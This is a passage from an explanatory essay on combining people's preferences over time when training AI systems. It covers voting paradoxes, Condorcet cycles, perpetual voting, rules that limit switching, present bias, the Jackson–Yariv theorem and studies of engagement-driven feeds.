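For a system that updates every two hours, these are nearly the same, and a reaction that lasts six hours matters. For a model that stays in use for ten weeks, six hours is less than 0.4% of the time. The level is the best forecast for most of that period, because the disturbance will have faded. The same answers should therefore get different weights in the two systems, even if both developers agree about how opinion is changing.

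Newer answers deserve more weight when people have learned something since the older ones. Participants in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* learned by acting on an AI's advice before rating it again. An answer given in the third hour of a news story is also newer than one from the day before, but the person giving it may know no more about which response is better.

In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, older answers from the people whose choices were least stable tended to lose some of their value. But applying the same discount to everyone would also reduce the weight of old answers from people whose preferences had not changed.

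Over a span of years, language models may already favor recent opinion, even without an explicit discount on older answers. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compared models' answers with successive waves of survey data and found that they matched the latest wave best. The paper attributes this partly to feedback from present-day annotators.

Son and colleagues point out that a developer can choose a target time other than the present and give answers less weight the further they are from it, whether before or after. A developer could use this to aim for people's preferences on the last quiet day before a story, if those seemed a better guide than their preferences in the hour after it.

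## Combining many people over many hours

After weighting the hours, a developer must still choose how to combine answers from people who responded in several of them. It can find the majority in each hour, or it can find each person's usual answer and then count people, and these two procedures can give opposite results.

### Counting hours or counting people

Suppose five people answer yes or no to the same question in three successive hours.

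| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | No | Yes | No |
| Dev | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eva | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Yes wins every hour by 3 to 2, yet three of the five people say no in most hours. Nurmi (1998), in *Voting paradoxes and referenda*, discusses the same pattern with three issues instead of three hours. It is a form of Ostrogorski's paradox, which originally concerned political parties. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) describes how most voters can support a party even though most voters disagree with it on most issues.

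Counting hours first gives each hour one vote, so yes wins 3–0. Counting people first gives each person one vote, so no wins 3–2. Fitting one score to the pooled answers gives each answer one vote, so yes wins 9–6. In pooled data, someone who responds in 20 hours counts 20 times as much as someone who responds once.

The better order depends on why people's answers vary. If each person has a steady view and sometimes misreports it, finding each person's usual answer before combining people removes some of the error. In the earlier case, A's supporters misreport more often than B's, so A gets only 49% although 55% of people prefer it. B wins however many hours the developer counts. If the developer instead asks everyone three times and uses each person's usual answer, A gets 52% and wins.

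If people's needs really differ from hour to hour, the usual answer doesn't show what they wanted at the time. Ana may have had a good reason to say yes in the first hour. An assistant that follows each hour's majority matches nine of the 15 answers in the table, while one that always says no matches six.

Even so, Ana, Ben and Cleo are each on the losing side in two of the three hours. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out in 1976 that a majority of voters can be in the minority on most decisions. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) notes that most people may then be happier if every decision goes the other way. Here, reversing all three decisions would give Ana, Ben and Cleo their preferred answer twice instead of once.

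According to *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023), most people cannot lose most decisions if the winning side averages at least three quarters of the vote. If they did, more than a quarter of all answers would be on the losing side. The hourly panel's usual 55% is far below this threshold. It could come from 10% of people who always choose A and 90% who choose it half the time. If the 90% leaned slightly toward B, most people would usually choose B even though A still averaged nearly 55%.

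Such reversals rarely happen by chance. *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox* examines the strict form, in which one side wins every issue but loses when each person gets one vote. In its models, the probability stays below 2% for three issues and a large electorate. But if one side's supporters misreport more often, as in the example with A at 49%, a large panel will regularly produce the paradox.

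Counting people first also requires the same people to return. If the developer draws a new sample every hour, it cannot find anyone's usual answer.

### Cycles and near ties

With three options, a majority can prefer A to B, another can prefer B to C, and a third can prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century mathematician who described it. Suppose the hourly panel adds a third option, C, which is a brief answer followed by a referral, and people rank the options in three ways:

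| Ranking | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 34% | 33% | 33% |
| B, then C, then A | 33% | 34% | 33% |
| C, then A, then B | 33% | 33% | 34% |
| Winner | A | B | C |

In the first hour, 67% prefer A to B, 67% prefer B to C, and 66% prefer C to A. A rule that discards the weakest of the conflicting majorities drops C's majority over A and picks A. In the second hour, A's majority over B is the weakest, so the rule picks B, and in the third hour it picks C. The Borda count gives the same three winners. Only one person in a hundred changes their ranking from one hour to the next, which is less than the typical chance error in a sample of 1,000.

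The hourly majority is also unstable when opinion is nearly tied. If 51% of people steadily prefer A and each hour's sample is new, B will get the majority in about a quarter of the hours. An assistant that follows the hourly majority will change its answer about nine times a day even though opinion has not changed.

In a near tie, about half the people get what they want whichever option wins, but in a cycle, about two-thirds prefer one particular alternative to whichever option wins. If the assistant switched whenever a majority preferred another option, it would keep going from A to C to B and back to A.

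Cycles can also appear with only two answers if people vote on schedules that cover several hours. In the table with Ana and the others, suppose the proposed schedule is no in all three hours. A majority prefers to change the first hour to yes, another majority prefers to change the second as well, and a third majority prefers to change the last. But Ana, Ben and Cleo prefer three noes to three yeses, so the process starts again. Nurmi explains that counting people first can lead to such cycles, whereas counting issues first cannot.

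### When a decision affects later preferences

So far, each hour's preferences have been independent of what the group chose before. Parkes and Procaccia (2013), in *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences*, study groups whose decisions change what members want next. Their main example is MoveOn, an American advocacy group with millions of members. Once the group has campaigned for the members' first choice of cause, they may prefer a different one.

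The model is a Markov decision process, a standard way of describing repeated choices under uncertainty. The state is the preference profile, which lists every member's current ranking of the options. The group chooses an option, and each member's ranking then changes with probabilities that depend on that ranking and the chosen option. A policy specifies which option to choose for every possible profile, so it is a voting rule.

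The designer also defines a reward, such as one point whenever the group chooses an option that beats every other head to head. The best policy maximizes

value = reward now + δ × expected value from the next step onward,

where δ is the time discount, the factor by which a benefit counts for less with each step of delay. It applies to future benefits, unlike the data discount γ, which applies to old answers.

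The number of possible profiles grows very quickly with the number of people. Five people ranking three options can produce 7,776 profiles, and a thousand people choosing between two options can produce 2 to the power of 1,000. Parkes and Procaccia reduce the number by grouping members whose preferences change in the same way and counting only how many members of each group hold each ranking. If all thousand people belong to one group and choose between two options, there are 1,001 distinguishable profiles.

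The policy with the highest reward may be a bad voting rule. If the designer earns a point whenever a favorite option wins, the policy with the highest reward chooses that option every time. Parkes and Procaccia therefore look for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy conditions from voting theory. One of these, the Pareto condition, requires that the group never choose Y when every member prefers X to Y.

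In *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, Kulkarni and Neth (2020) reject this condition for groups that want to maximize long-run welfare. Suppose every member values X at 10 and Y at 8 this week. If the group chooses X, the best option next week will be worth only 2 to each member, but if it chooses Y, the best option will be worth 9. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, X is worth 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8 over the two weeks and Y is worth 8 + 0.9 × 9 = 16.1. The best long-run policy is therefore to choose Y, although everyone currently prefers X.

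They keep a Pareto condition on the reward for each step, so X must still score higher than Y this week. They also require that the comparison between two options does not depend on a third, that it does not matter which member holds which preferences, and that changing the zero point of anyone's scale or the unit of everyone's makes no difference. Together, these four conditions imply that the reward ranks options by the sum of members' utilities.

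Parkes and Procaccia disagree with Kulkarni and Neth about how much to trust a forecast. Parkes and Procaccia's condition prevents a designer from overriding members' unanimous wish because a model predicts they will be glad later. Kulkarni and Neth's approach permits this. It also requires utilities that can be compared between people, which a choice between A and B does not provide. Parkes and Procaccia take the probabilities of preference change as given and suggest estimating them with machine learning or methods from marketing and psychology. Without a model that has a record of accurate forecasts, a developer has good reason to keep the stricter condition.

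These policies also depend only on present preferences, so their choices don't change when the same people have lost the last ten decisions. Parkes and Procaccia note that one could add past events to the state, but a policy would then no longer be an ordinary voting rule.

### Giving a minority its share of decisions

*Perpetual Voting* (Lackner, 2020) develops rules that do use the history of past decisions. In his example, five friends have dinner together every week. Three always prefer French food and two always prefer Indian. Majority rule sends them to a French restaurant every week, but Lackner considers it fair to choose French 60% of the time and Indian 40%.

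One of his rules, Perpetual Consensus, achieves this with weights that change after each decision. Everyone starts with a weight of 1, and the option whose supporters have the most total weight wins. With five voters, the winning option's supporters then lose a total weight of 5, each losing the same amount, and everyone gains 1.

| Week | Total weight for French | Total weight for Indian | Choice |
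|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | French |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | Indian |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | French |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | Indian |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | French |

After the fifth week the weights return to 3 and 2, and the pattern repeats. A group of 1,000 people with the same 60–40 split would follow the same sequence.

Sharing decisions reduces the average number of satisfied diners. Under majority rule, 60% of people get their preferred food each week, while under Perpetual Consensus the average is 52%, but the minority gets its choice in two weeks out of five instead of never. The reduction is smaller when the sides are closer in size. *Temporal Elections* (Elkind, Neoh and Teh, 2024) gives the example of a 51–49 split, where maximizing total satisfaction leaves almost half the people with nothing in every round. Sharing those decisions proportionally would lower average satisfaction by only about one percentage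 point.

*Perpetual Voting* (2021), a follow-up with the same main title, points out that people who always lose may also stop voting. If half the minority in a 60–40 split stopped answering, the measured majority would rise to 75%, a composition effect caused by the decision rule itself.

Lackner tested eight rules, including ordinary approval voting, against three conditions. First, when preferences are fixed and each person supports one option, every group should get its proportional share. Second, a unanimous decision should not affect later ones. Third, there should be a limit on how many decisions anyone can go without a favorable result. Only Perpetual Consensus met all three. Its proven limit is ten decisions for five people, but about 250,000 for 1,000 people, or almost 29 years of hourly votes. This limit covers the worst possible pattern of changing preferences, and two large groups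 with steady preferences would wait only a few decisions.

No rule can guarantee every individual a fair share. Suppose eight people face three yes-or-no decisions, and each person wants a different combination of results. Whatever the group decides, one person will disagree with all three decisions, even though half the group wanted the same result as that person each time.

Researchers have therefore defined guarantees for groups that agree. Elkind, Obraztsova and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Proportionality in Temporal Voting*, use the formula

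rounds owed to a group = rounds in which its members agree × its share of voters,

rounded down. A group with 40% of voters is owed four rounds out of ten if its members always agree, and two if they agree in only five. Under the weakest guarantee, at least one member of any group owed a round must get a favorable decision. Stronger guarantees require the number of favorable decisions to match what the group is owed.

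Teh (2026), in *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting*, calculates how much total satisfaction these guarantees can cost. For n voters who each approve of something in every round, and at least as many rounds ℓ as voters, the best total without the weakest guarantee is at most

ℓ / (ℓ − n + 2√n − 1)

times the best total with it. For 100 voters, this ratio is about 5.3 over 100 rounds but only 1.09 over 1,000. The weakest guarantee therefore becomes almost free over a long period, because satisfying each voter once takes up few of the rounds. The stronger guarantees can remain expensive. Even when there are several times as many rounds as voters, their worst-case cost can grow in proportion to √n.

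These are worst cases, and they involve many voters whose tastes nobody else shares. In the dinner example, the ratio is only 60/52, or about 1.15. Teh also assumes that the group knows everyone's preferences for all rounds in advance. The survey *Temporal Fairness in Multiwinner Voting* (Elkind, Obraztsova and Teh, 2023) calls this the offline setting and contrasts it with the online setting, in which future preferences are unknown, as they are for the hourly panel.

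Taking turns can be better for everyone than repeated compromise. In *Fair and Efficient Social Choice in Dynamic Settings*, Freeman, Zahedi and Conitzer consider two people with three options, which are one worth 3 to the first person and nothing to the second, the reverse, and a compromise worth 1 to each. The compromise looks fairest in a single round, but over many rounds, alternating between the first two options gives each person an average of 1.5 per round.

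Rules with memory also give people a reason to misreport. If French food is certain to win this week, one of its supporters can pretend to want something else and save their voting weight for a closer vote. Lackner acknowledges this free-rider problem and leaves open what weight to give people who join late or miss rounds. Both would affect a panel whose members come and go.

A more basic difficulty for an AI assistant is that someone who asks it a single question during an A hour gains nothing from a later B hour, whereas the friends who lose one week also attend the next dinner. Sharing also makes little sense if one of the answers is dangerous. Lackner excludes high-stakes political decisions, particularly when some voters hold extreme views that would harm society.

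### Rules that limit switching

The friends in the table change restaurants four times in five weeks. For an assistant, frequent changes can confuse users and require repeated testing, so a developer may want a rule that favors the answer already in use. *Temporal Fairness in Multiwinner Voting* describes some election models that limit the share of committee members who can change from one round to the next. An assistant that gives either A or B cannot make a partial change, but there are three simple alternatives, which the hourly panel can illustrate.

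One approach is to require a margin before switching. If the assistant gives A and switches only when at least 55% choose B, a steady 51% majority for A will almost never produce a switch by chance. Requiring more than two-thirds also prevents a cycle among three options. Each person can agree with at most two of the three comparisons in the cycle, so the majorities add up to at most 200% and cannot all exceed two-thirds.

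With a two-thirds requirement, the assistant would ignore the 59% majority for B during the six-hour news story, but it would also ignore a permanent 59% majority for B. If it had started with B, it would keep giving B even though 55% normally want A, so the result would depend on which answer came first.

A smaller margin can be worse than none. Suppose the requirement is 57%. The assistant will almost certainly switch to B within the first two hours of the story. Afterward, A returns to its usual 55% and reaches 57% by chance in only about one hour in ten. The assistant will therefore keep giving B, the less popular answer, for nine or ten hours on average.

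The assistant could also wait until B has had a majority for, say, seven consecutive hours before switching to it. It would then ignore the six-hour story and follow a lasting 59% majority after seven hours. This is close to the shortest possible delay for a rule that ignores six-hour drops. But if a story lasted ten hours, the assistant would give B for the last three hours and for seven more after opinion recovered.

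The developer can also keep a running total and switch the assistant from A to B only when the total reaches a fixed threshold. Each hour, the developer adds the number of people who prefer B minus the number who prefer A, without letting the total fall below zero. During the story, 590 people choose B and 410 choose A, so the total grows by 180 an hour and reaches 1,080 after six hours. With a threshold of 1,500, the assistant does not switch. It would switch after nine hours if a majority of this size lasted, and after three hours if the majority were 75%.

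| Rule, starting from A | Six-hour story | Lasting 59% for B | Lasting 51% for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow each hour's majority | Gives B for six hours | Switches at once | Switches back and forth |
| Require two-thirds | Keeps A | Never switches | Never switches |
| Require seven hours in a row | Keeps A | Switches after seven hours | Switches after a little over a day on average |
| Charge 1,500 | Keeps A | Switches after nine hours | Switches after about three days |

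A required margin gives the status quo a permanent advantage, while the other two rules mainly delay the change. The charge seems the most reasonable for an assistant because a large majority overcomes it quickly and a narrow one slowly. It also lets the developer set the length of the delay by estimating how much testing and confusion a change would cause.

### What carries over to training

Voting theory usually assumes a series of separate decisions. Training instead produces one model that answers everybody until the next version replaces it, so only some of the theory's results apply directly.

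The order of aggregation matters just as much in training, because fitting a reward model to pooled comparisons gives each answer, rather than each person, equal weight. A developer with annotator identifiers could give each person the same total weight. That would stop frequent annotators from dominating, but it would not make the model reflect each person's usual answer. In the example with Ana and the others, everyone answered three times, so "yes" would still get 60% with equal weights.

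Cycles matter less because a model can mix its answers. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that train a model by comparing its answers with a competing model's. Without a penalty for departing from the starting model, the goal is a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time against any other policy. In the first hour of the cycle above, this policy gives A 34% of the time, B 32% and C 34%. In the second hour, it gives A and B 34% each and C 32%. No answer's share changes by more than two percentage points, even though the vote has a different winner.

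This does not help when there are only two options. If 51% prefer A, the policy that wins the most comparisons gives A every time, and at 49% it gives B every time. Under the idealized form of RLHF, the output changes more gradually. With β = 10 and a starting model that gives A and B equally often, the trained model gives A 60% of the time when 51% prefer A, and 40% of the time when 49% do.

The same formula can produce proportional shares. With β = 1, a model trained on a steady 60–40 split gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, but with β = 10 it gives A 98% of the time. By choosing β, a developer also sets how much influence the minority has, perhaps without intending to. But a random mixture does not guarantee a fair share to someone who asks only a few questions. With β = 1, someone who prefers B and asks five times has an 8% chance of never getting it. In Lackner's simulations of 20 decisions,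 a lottery-based rule gave fewer people their fair share than most of the rules that kept track of past decisions.

Those rules are difficult to apply to a shared model because they depend on who won earlier decisions, and a trained model gives the same distribution of answers to everyone. A developer could treat different questions as the rounds, so that a group that loses on one topic gets its way on another. But it is hard to justify giving someone a less popular answer to a medical question only because other people lost a vote about politics.

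The dynamic models apply to the developer more than to the assistant. In Parkes and Procaccia's terms, the policy corresponds to the developer's procedure for turning each new set of preferences into a model, and the model is the chosen option. Cai and colleagues treat changing human values as a separate challenge from finding a policy that wins comparisons under fixed preferences.

Limits on switching carry over most easily. When training starts from the version already in use, the penalty for moving away from the starting model discourages switching. If every round starts from the same older model, the penalty instead favors that model's answers, even after users have become used to different ones.

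A developer can also require a new version to beat the current one by some margin, or for some number of days, before releasing it. But users in such a test compare whole models, each of which answers thousands of questions. As in Ostrogorski's paradox, most users may prefer the new version overall even though, on most questions, a majority prefers the current version's answer.

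## Time inconsistency in people and in groups

Members of the hourly panel might plan to choose the detailed answer (A) in the hours after an upsetting story breaks, but then choose the referral (B) when that time comes. Voting rules do not determine which answer to count. Such a switch may be time inconsistency, but noise or learning can also cause it.

### Telling it apart from noise and learning

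To check for noise, the developer can ask the same 1,000 people the same question on two quiet mornings. Random switches largely cancel out, so perhaps 75 switch from A to B and 75 from B to A. If 215 people then switch to B during the story and only 75 switch to A, noise does not explain the difference of 140.

To check whether people switch because they learned something, the developer can describe the news in the advance question. Instead of asking about "an upsetting story", it can ask what the assistant should do after a report that a detailed answer had led someone to harm. People who choose B in advance are responding to the facts. If people plan on A given that description but choose B when a matching report appears, the facts do not explain the switch. They may still have learned how such a story makes them feel, which a description cannot fully convey.

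A one-sided switch does not prove inconsistency if people can learn something in between. Suppose a panel member thinks that 30% of such stories are false alarms, after which A would be better for her by 10 points, and that the other 70% are serious, after which B would be better by one point. Before she knows which kind of story is coming, A is better on average by

0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.3 points.

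Once she knows, she switches to B 70% of the time, and all her choices are consistent. We could rule out this explanation only if she switched no matter what she learned.

Regret does not prove inconsistency either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) retells a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn about a man who wears an electrical device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each step up pays him $10,000 and increases the current by too little to feel, but he can never permanently go back down. He always prefers the next setting to the current one, although he would much rather stop at 0 than at 1,000, where he would be in agony. His preferences never change, but following them one step at a time leads him to an outcome he regrets. A developer who asks users only whether each small update is better than the last version could have the same problem.

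### Present bias in one person

The best-known form of time inconsistency is present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is available now. It differs from ordinary impatience. Someone without present bias whose time discount (δ) is 0.8 per day values a benefit of 15 tomorrow at 12 today, so she prefers it to a benefit of 10 today. She would make the same choice between 10 in a month and 15 a day after that, because the extra month reduces both values in the same proportion.

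Now suppose that someone has a daily time discount of 0.95 but also counts everything that is not immediate at 60% of its value. He values 15 tomorrow at 15 × 0.95 × 0.6 = 8.55, so he takes 10 today. If the choice is between 10 in ten days and 15 in eleven, the 60% applies to both, so he values them at about 3.6 and 5.1 and plans to wait for the 15. When the tenth day comes, the 10 is immediate, and he takes it instead.

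The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a person who wants to save for retirement but, at each chance to save, prefers to spend the money on one more small indulgence. An AI system that learned from this person's purchases would infer that he did not want to save.

### How consistent people can form an inconsistent group

A group can behave as if it had present bias even if none of its members has it. Jackson and Yariv (2011) illustrate this in *Collective Dynamic Choice* with two people, Constantine and Patience, who share every benefit and choose whatever gives them the highest total value. Constantine's discount factor is 0.5 per day and Patience's is 0.8.

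If they can each have 10 today or 15 tomorrow, the totals are

10 + 10 = 20 and 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5,

so they take the 10. If the choice is between 10 tomorrow and 15 in two days, the totals are

10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and 15 × (0.5² + 0.8²) = 13.35,

so they plan to wait for the 15. But if they add up their values again tomorrow, 10 will be available immediately, and they will take it.

Constantine always prefers the earlier benefit, and Patience always prefers the later one. In the immediate choice, Constantine loses 2.5 by waiting and Patience gains 2. When both benefits are a day further off, Constantine's loss halves to 1.25, while Patience's gain only shrinks to 1.6. Her preferences increasingly dominate the total as the benefits become more distant. Ten days out, a benefit counts about 110 times as much for her as for him.

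If a large population's daily discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, adding up everyone's values discounts a benefit t days away by a factor of 1 / (1 + t). The group is then present-biased in a way psychologists call hyperbolic discounting, which they often use to describe present bias in individuals.

### The theorem and why it holds

Jackson and Yariv proved that adding up values is not the only method with this problem. They assume that everyone receives the same stream of benefits and that each person discounts it at a constant rate, but that the rates differ. The group ranks streams with a single smooth scoring function, which must meet three conditions:

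- If everyone prefers one stream to another, the group does too (Pareto efficiency).
- No single person's preferences determine the ranking (no dictator).
- Adding the same benefit at the start of two streams never changes which one the group prefers, and periods in which two streams are equal do not affect the comparison (time consistency, as Jackson and Yariv define it).

No scoring function can meet all three.

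The proof starts from a result by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, which implies that a group meeting the third condition must use one constant time discount. If that discount differs from every member's, the group will rank some pair of streams in the opposite order from all its members.

Suppose one member of a group cares only about today (δ = 0), another values all days equally (δ = 1), and the group uses the average, 0.5. They compare a stream of benefits of 10, 10 and 10 over three days with a stream of 11, 4 and 16. The impatient member prefers the second stream by 11 to 10, and the patient member prefers it by 31 to 30. The group values the first at 17.5 and the second at 17, so it rejects the stream that both members prefer. To avoid such cases, the group has to use one member's discount factor and, by a similar argument, that member's way of valuing benefits.

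The problem arises only when there are at least three periods. With only two, the group could safely use the average discount. The problem also disappears if everyone has the same time discount, even if they value the benefits differently.

### Voting instead of adding up values

Majority voting does not solve the problem for streams of benefits. Add a third member with a time discount of 0.5 and a third stream of 12, 4 and 13. Jackson and Yariv's example then gives these values:

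| Stream | Member with δ = 0 | Member with δ = 0.5 | Member with δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

One majority prefers the stream 11, 4, 16 to 10, 10, 10. A second majority prefers 12, 4, 13 to 11, 4, 16, and a third majority prefers 10, 10, 10 to 12, 4, 13. This is a Condorcet cycle like the one among the panel's three answers. Jackson and Yariv proved that majority voting always produces such cycles for some streams unless more than half the group share the same time discount. The member with the middle discount therefore does not decide every vote.

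Voting works better for a single choice between an earlier and a later benefit. Constantine would vote for the 10 and Patience for the 15 however far away both were, so the majority in a larger group of such people would never reverse. But the reversal can return when a developer fits a Bradley–Terry model to noisy choices, because people choose less consistently when they care less about the difference between the options. If the pair's values are also their Bradley–Terry scores, a population split equally between people like Constantine and people like Patience would choose the later benefit 47.8% of the time when the earlier one is immediate and 52.7% of the time when both are delayed by a day.

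### What happens in the laboratory

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) tested how people choose for others who discount future benefits at different rates. Sixty participants at a California laboratory chose between payoffs for groups of three. The researchers created each member's discount by paying less for benefits labeled as later, without making anyone wait for the money.

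In one choice, two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third received 80 either way. An immediate benefit of 105 was worth 105 to both of the first two, while a later benefit of 160 was worth 32 to the first and 144 to the second. When both benefits were delayed by one more period, the earlier one was worth 21 and 95 to them, and the later one 6 and 130. More than a third of the participants chose the earlier benefit in the immediate version and the later one in the delayed version.

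Across three such pairs, 75% of participants were present-biased, and only one of the 60 was consistent. Random choices would almost never produce that many. Slightly under a third chose as if they cared only about the total payoff, while the others also seemed to care about inequality.

These participants were choosing alone on behalf of others. Denant Boemont, Diecidue and L'Haridon (2016) studied actual groups and found nearly the opposite. The groups were patient and highly consistent, although individuals were neither patient nor consistent. Exchanging information about how they meant to vote helped the groups settle on stable decisions. The theorem proves that inconsistency must occur for some streams of benefits, but not how often real groups will face those streams.

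### Three properties that look alike

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that the theorem runs together three different properties. Suppose Constantine and Patience answer these questions:

| Day of the question | Choice | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 on Monday or 15 on Tuesday | 10 |
| Monday | 10 on Tuesday or 15 on Wednesday | 15 |
| Tuesday | 10 on Tuesday or 15 on Wednesday | ? |

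In economics, stationarity requires the two Monday answers to match, so that delaying both benefits equally never changes the choice. It does not concern whether opinions change while a developer collects data. Time consistency requires people to choose on Tuesday what they planned on Monday for the same dates. Time invariance requires them to treat "today or tomorrow" the same way on Tuesday as on Monday.

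Any two of these properties imply the third. The pair's Monday answers violate stationarity, so on Tuesday the pair must violate either time consistency, by taking the 10, or time invariance, by waiting for the 15. Jackson and Yariv's conclusion that such groups are inconsistent depends on assuming time invariance. Millner and Heal also point out that the laboratory participants made all their choices at one time, so the experiment showed violations of stationarity but could not test whether anyone would abandon a plan.

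The distinction between stationarity and time consistency matters for individuals too. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that stationarity has no intuitive appeal, since a person can want wine on one particular day without ever changing their mind about it. Halevy (2015) tested the two properties separately in the experiments reported in *Time Consistency*. At least half of the participants were time-consistent, but only three quarters of those had stationary preferences. About half of the inconsistent participants did have stationary preferences, so present bias cannot be the main reason for their inconsistency. A developer who asks people on a single day about near and distant benefits will therefore misclassify many of them.

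Millner and Heal show how a group can keep its plans by changing its members' weights over time. Each person's weight after t days must be proportional to

starting weight × δᵗ.

Constantine and Patience begin with equal weights. On Tuesday he has 38% of the weight and she has 62%, so the 15 on Wednesday is worth 10.27 and beats the immediate 10. After ten days she has 99%. The group is consistent and formally has no dictator, but Constantine has lost almost all influence.

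They defend such weights with a story about twins who inherit equal shares of a fortune. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who treats every day as a fresh start would take some of Bertha's savings to make the twins equal again, which most people would consider unfair. Millner and Heal find time invariance more realistic when different people decide at different times, as when each generation sets its own policy for extracting oil.

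### What this means for retraining

Suppose an AI tutor can give students either a worked solution, which is worth 10 to each of them this week, or a guided exercise, which is worth 15 a week later. Half the students have a weekly discount factor of 0.5 and half have one of 0.8. A developer who adds up the students' discounted values, counting everyone equally, will choose the worked solution for this week and plan to switch to the exercise next week. But if the developer retrains the tutor every week using the same method, they will choose the worked solution each time and the students will never get the exercise.

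The developer follows time invariance by counting everyone equally at each retraining. To drop it, the developer would have to carry the students' changing weights from one version of the tutor to the next. The tutor would then switch to the exercise on schedule, but after ten retrainings the impatient half of the students would have less than 1% of the influence. The developer would also need to know each student's time discount, choose a starting date and decide what weight to give students who join later.

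The story of the twins does not fully justify this, because Ada has already enjoyed her money, while the impatient students have had only one week of worked solutions. An assistant's users also come and go, so its situation is partly like the oil-producing country's. A developer may have to choose between accepting some reversals and binding later versions to an earlier plan.

The theorem is about benefits that arrive at different times, so it does not explain reactions to news. The hourly panel's drop from 55% to 41% for A could happen in a group whose members all discounted the future equally, or in a single person. The theorem would apply to the panel only if the benefits of A and B arrived at different times, for example if the referral were more comforting today and the detailed answer more useful next month.

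### A user with two selves

Systems that learn from behavior face a related problem, because when people act on impulse, their actions show what tempted them, which may differ from what they wanted. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that tries to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay.

In the model, a user looks at one item after another. With probability p, an item appeals to the user's impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to leave. The reflective self gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Every item also takes up time that would be worth W elsewhere. The averages are

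items viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p),

net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p).

The first part of each formula covers the time when the user's reflective self wants to be there, and the second covers the time when the user cannot stop. A user who expects a negative net benefit stays away.

With v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the reflective self wants ten items on average. Making the content harder to put down has these effects:

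| Impulsive pull, p | Average items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 15 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 | 0 |

As p rises, visits get longer and users appear happier to the platform, until they suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if only p changes, the content that keeps people longest always leaves them with no net benefit. But if p is 0 and the reflective self wants 15 items, a 15-item visit has a net benefit of 7.5, so the length of a visit does not show whether the user benefited.

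Content with more impulsive appeal may also be more valuable, in which case longer visits and greater benefit can go together up to a point. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this kind of content to salad and the harmful kind to potato chips. A host who refills whichever bowl empties fastest helps guests when they are eating salad but may harm them when they are eating chips.

The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. Kleinberg and colleagues state this as their perspective without arguing that it always holds. The assumption is plausible for someone who has scrolled for two hours past bedtime, but less so for someone who plans a joyless evening and ends up enjoying a film.

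### Engagement and stated preferences

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared what Twitter's algorithm selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. The algorithm favored posts it predicted users would engage with, for example by replying or lingering. For each post, users then said whether they wanted to see posts like it.

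Overall, they rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher than the chronological feed (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. Posts in the algorithm's selection also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the other political side, by 0.24. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

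When Milli and colleagues ranked the same posts by users' stated preferences, anger and hostility fell. Hostility fell almost entirely because users saw fewer attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Reflection therefore does not necessarily make people more open-minded. The ranking drew on only about 20 posts per user, so the result might differ with a larger selection.

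More recent evidence suggests that the type of behavior matters. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter). Users' stated values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that the algorithm amplified. Users mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values. The content they replied to matched much less well, and among Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, perhaps because people reply to posts that annoy them. X can weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, which may explain why the amplified values didn't match users' own, though Epstein and colleagues did not test this experimentally.

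The two studies show that a system trained on engagement can learn something quite different from what its users would say they want. They don't show that people are inconsistent over time, because neither compared a person's plan with what that person later did. A reply may express disagreement rather than a lapse of self-control, and a survey answer may reflect how people like to see themselves.

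### Asking in advance and asking again

A developer who suspects time inconsistency can ask people what they want before the tempting or upsetting moment arrives. Advance answers are useful for foreseeable situations, such as whether a tutor should refuse to give away solutions the night before a deadline, but less reliable for situations people have never experienced. The developer can also ask what people would want if they learned certain facts, but cannot list every fact they might learn.

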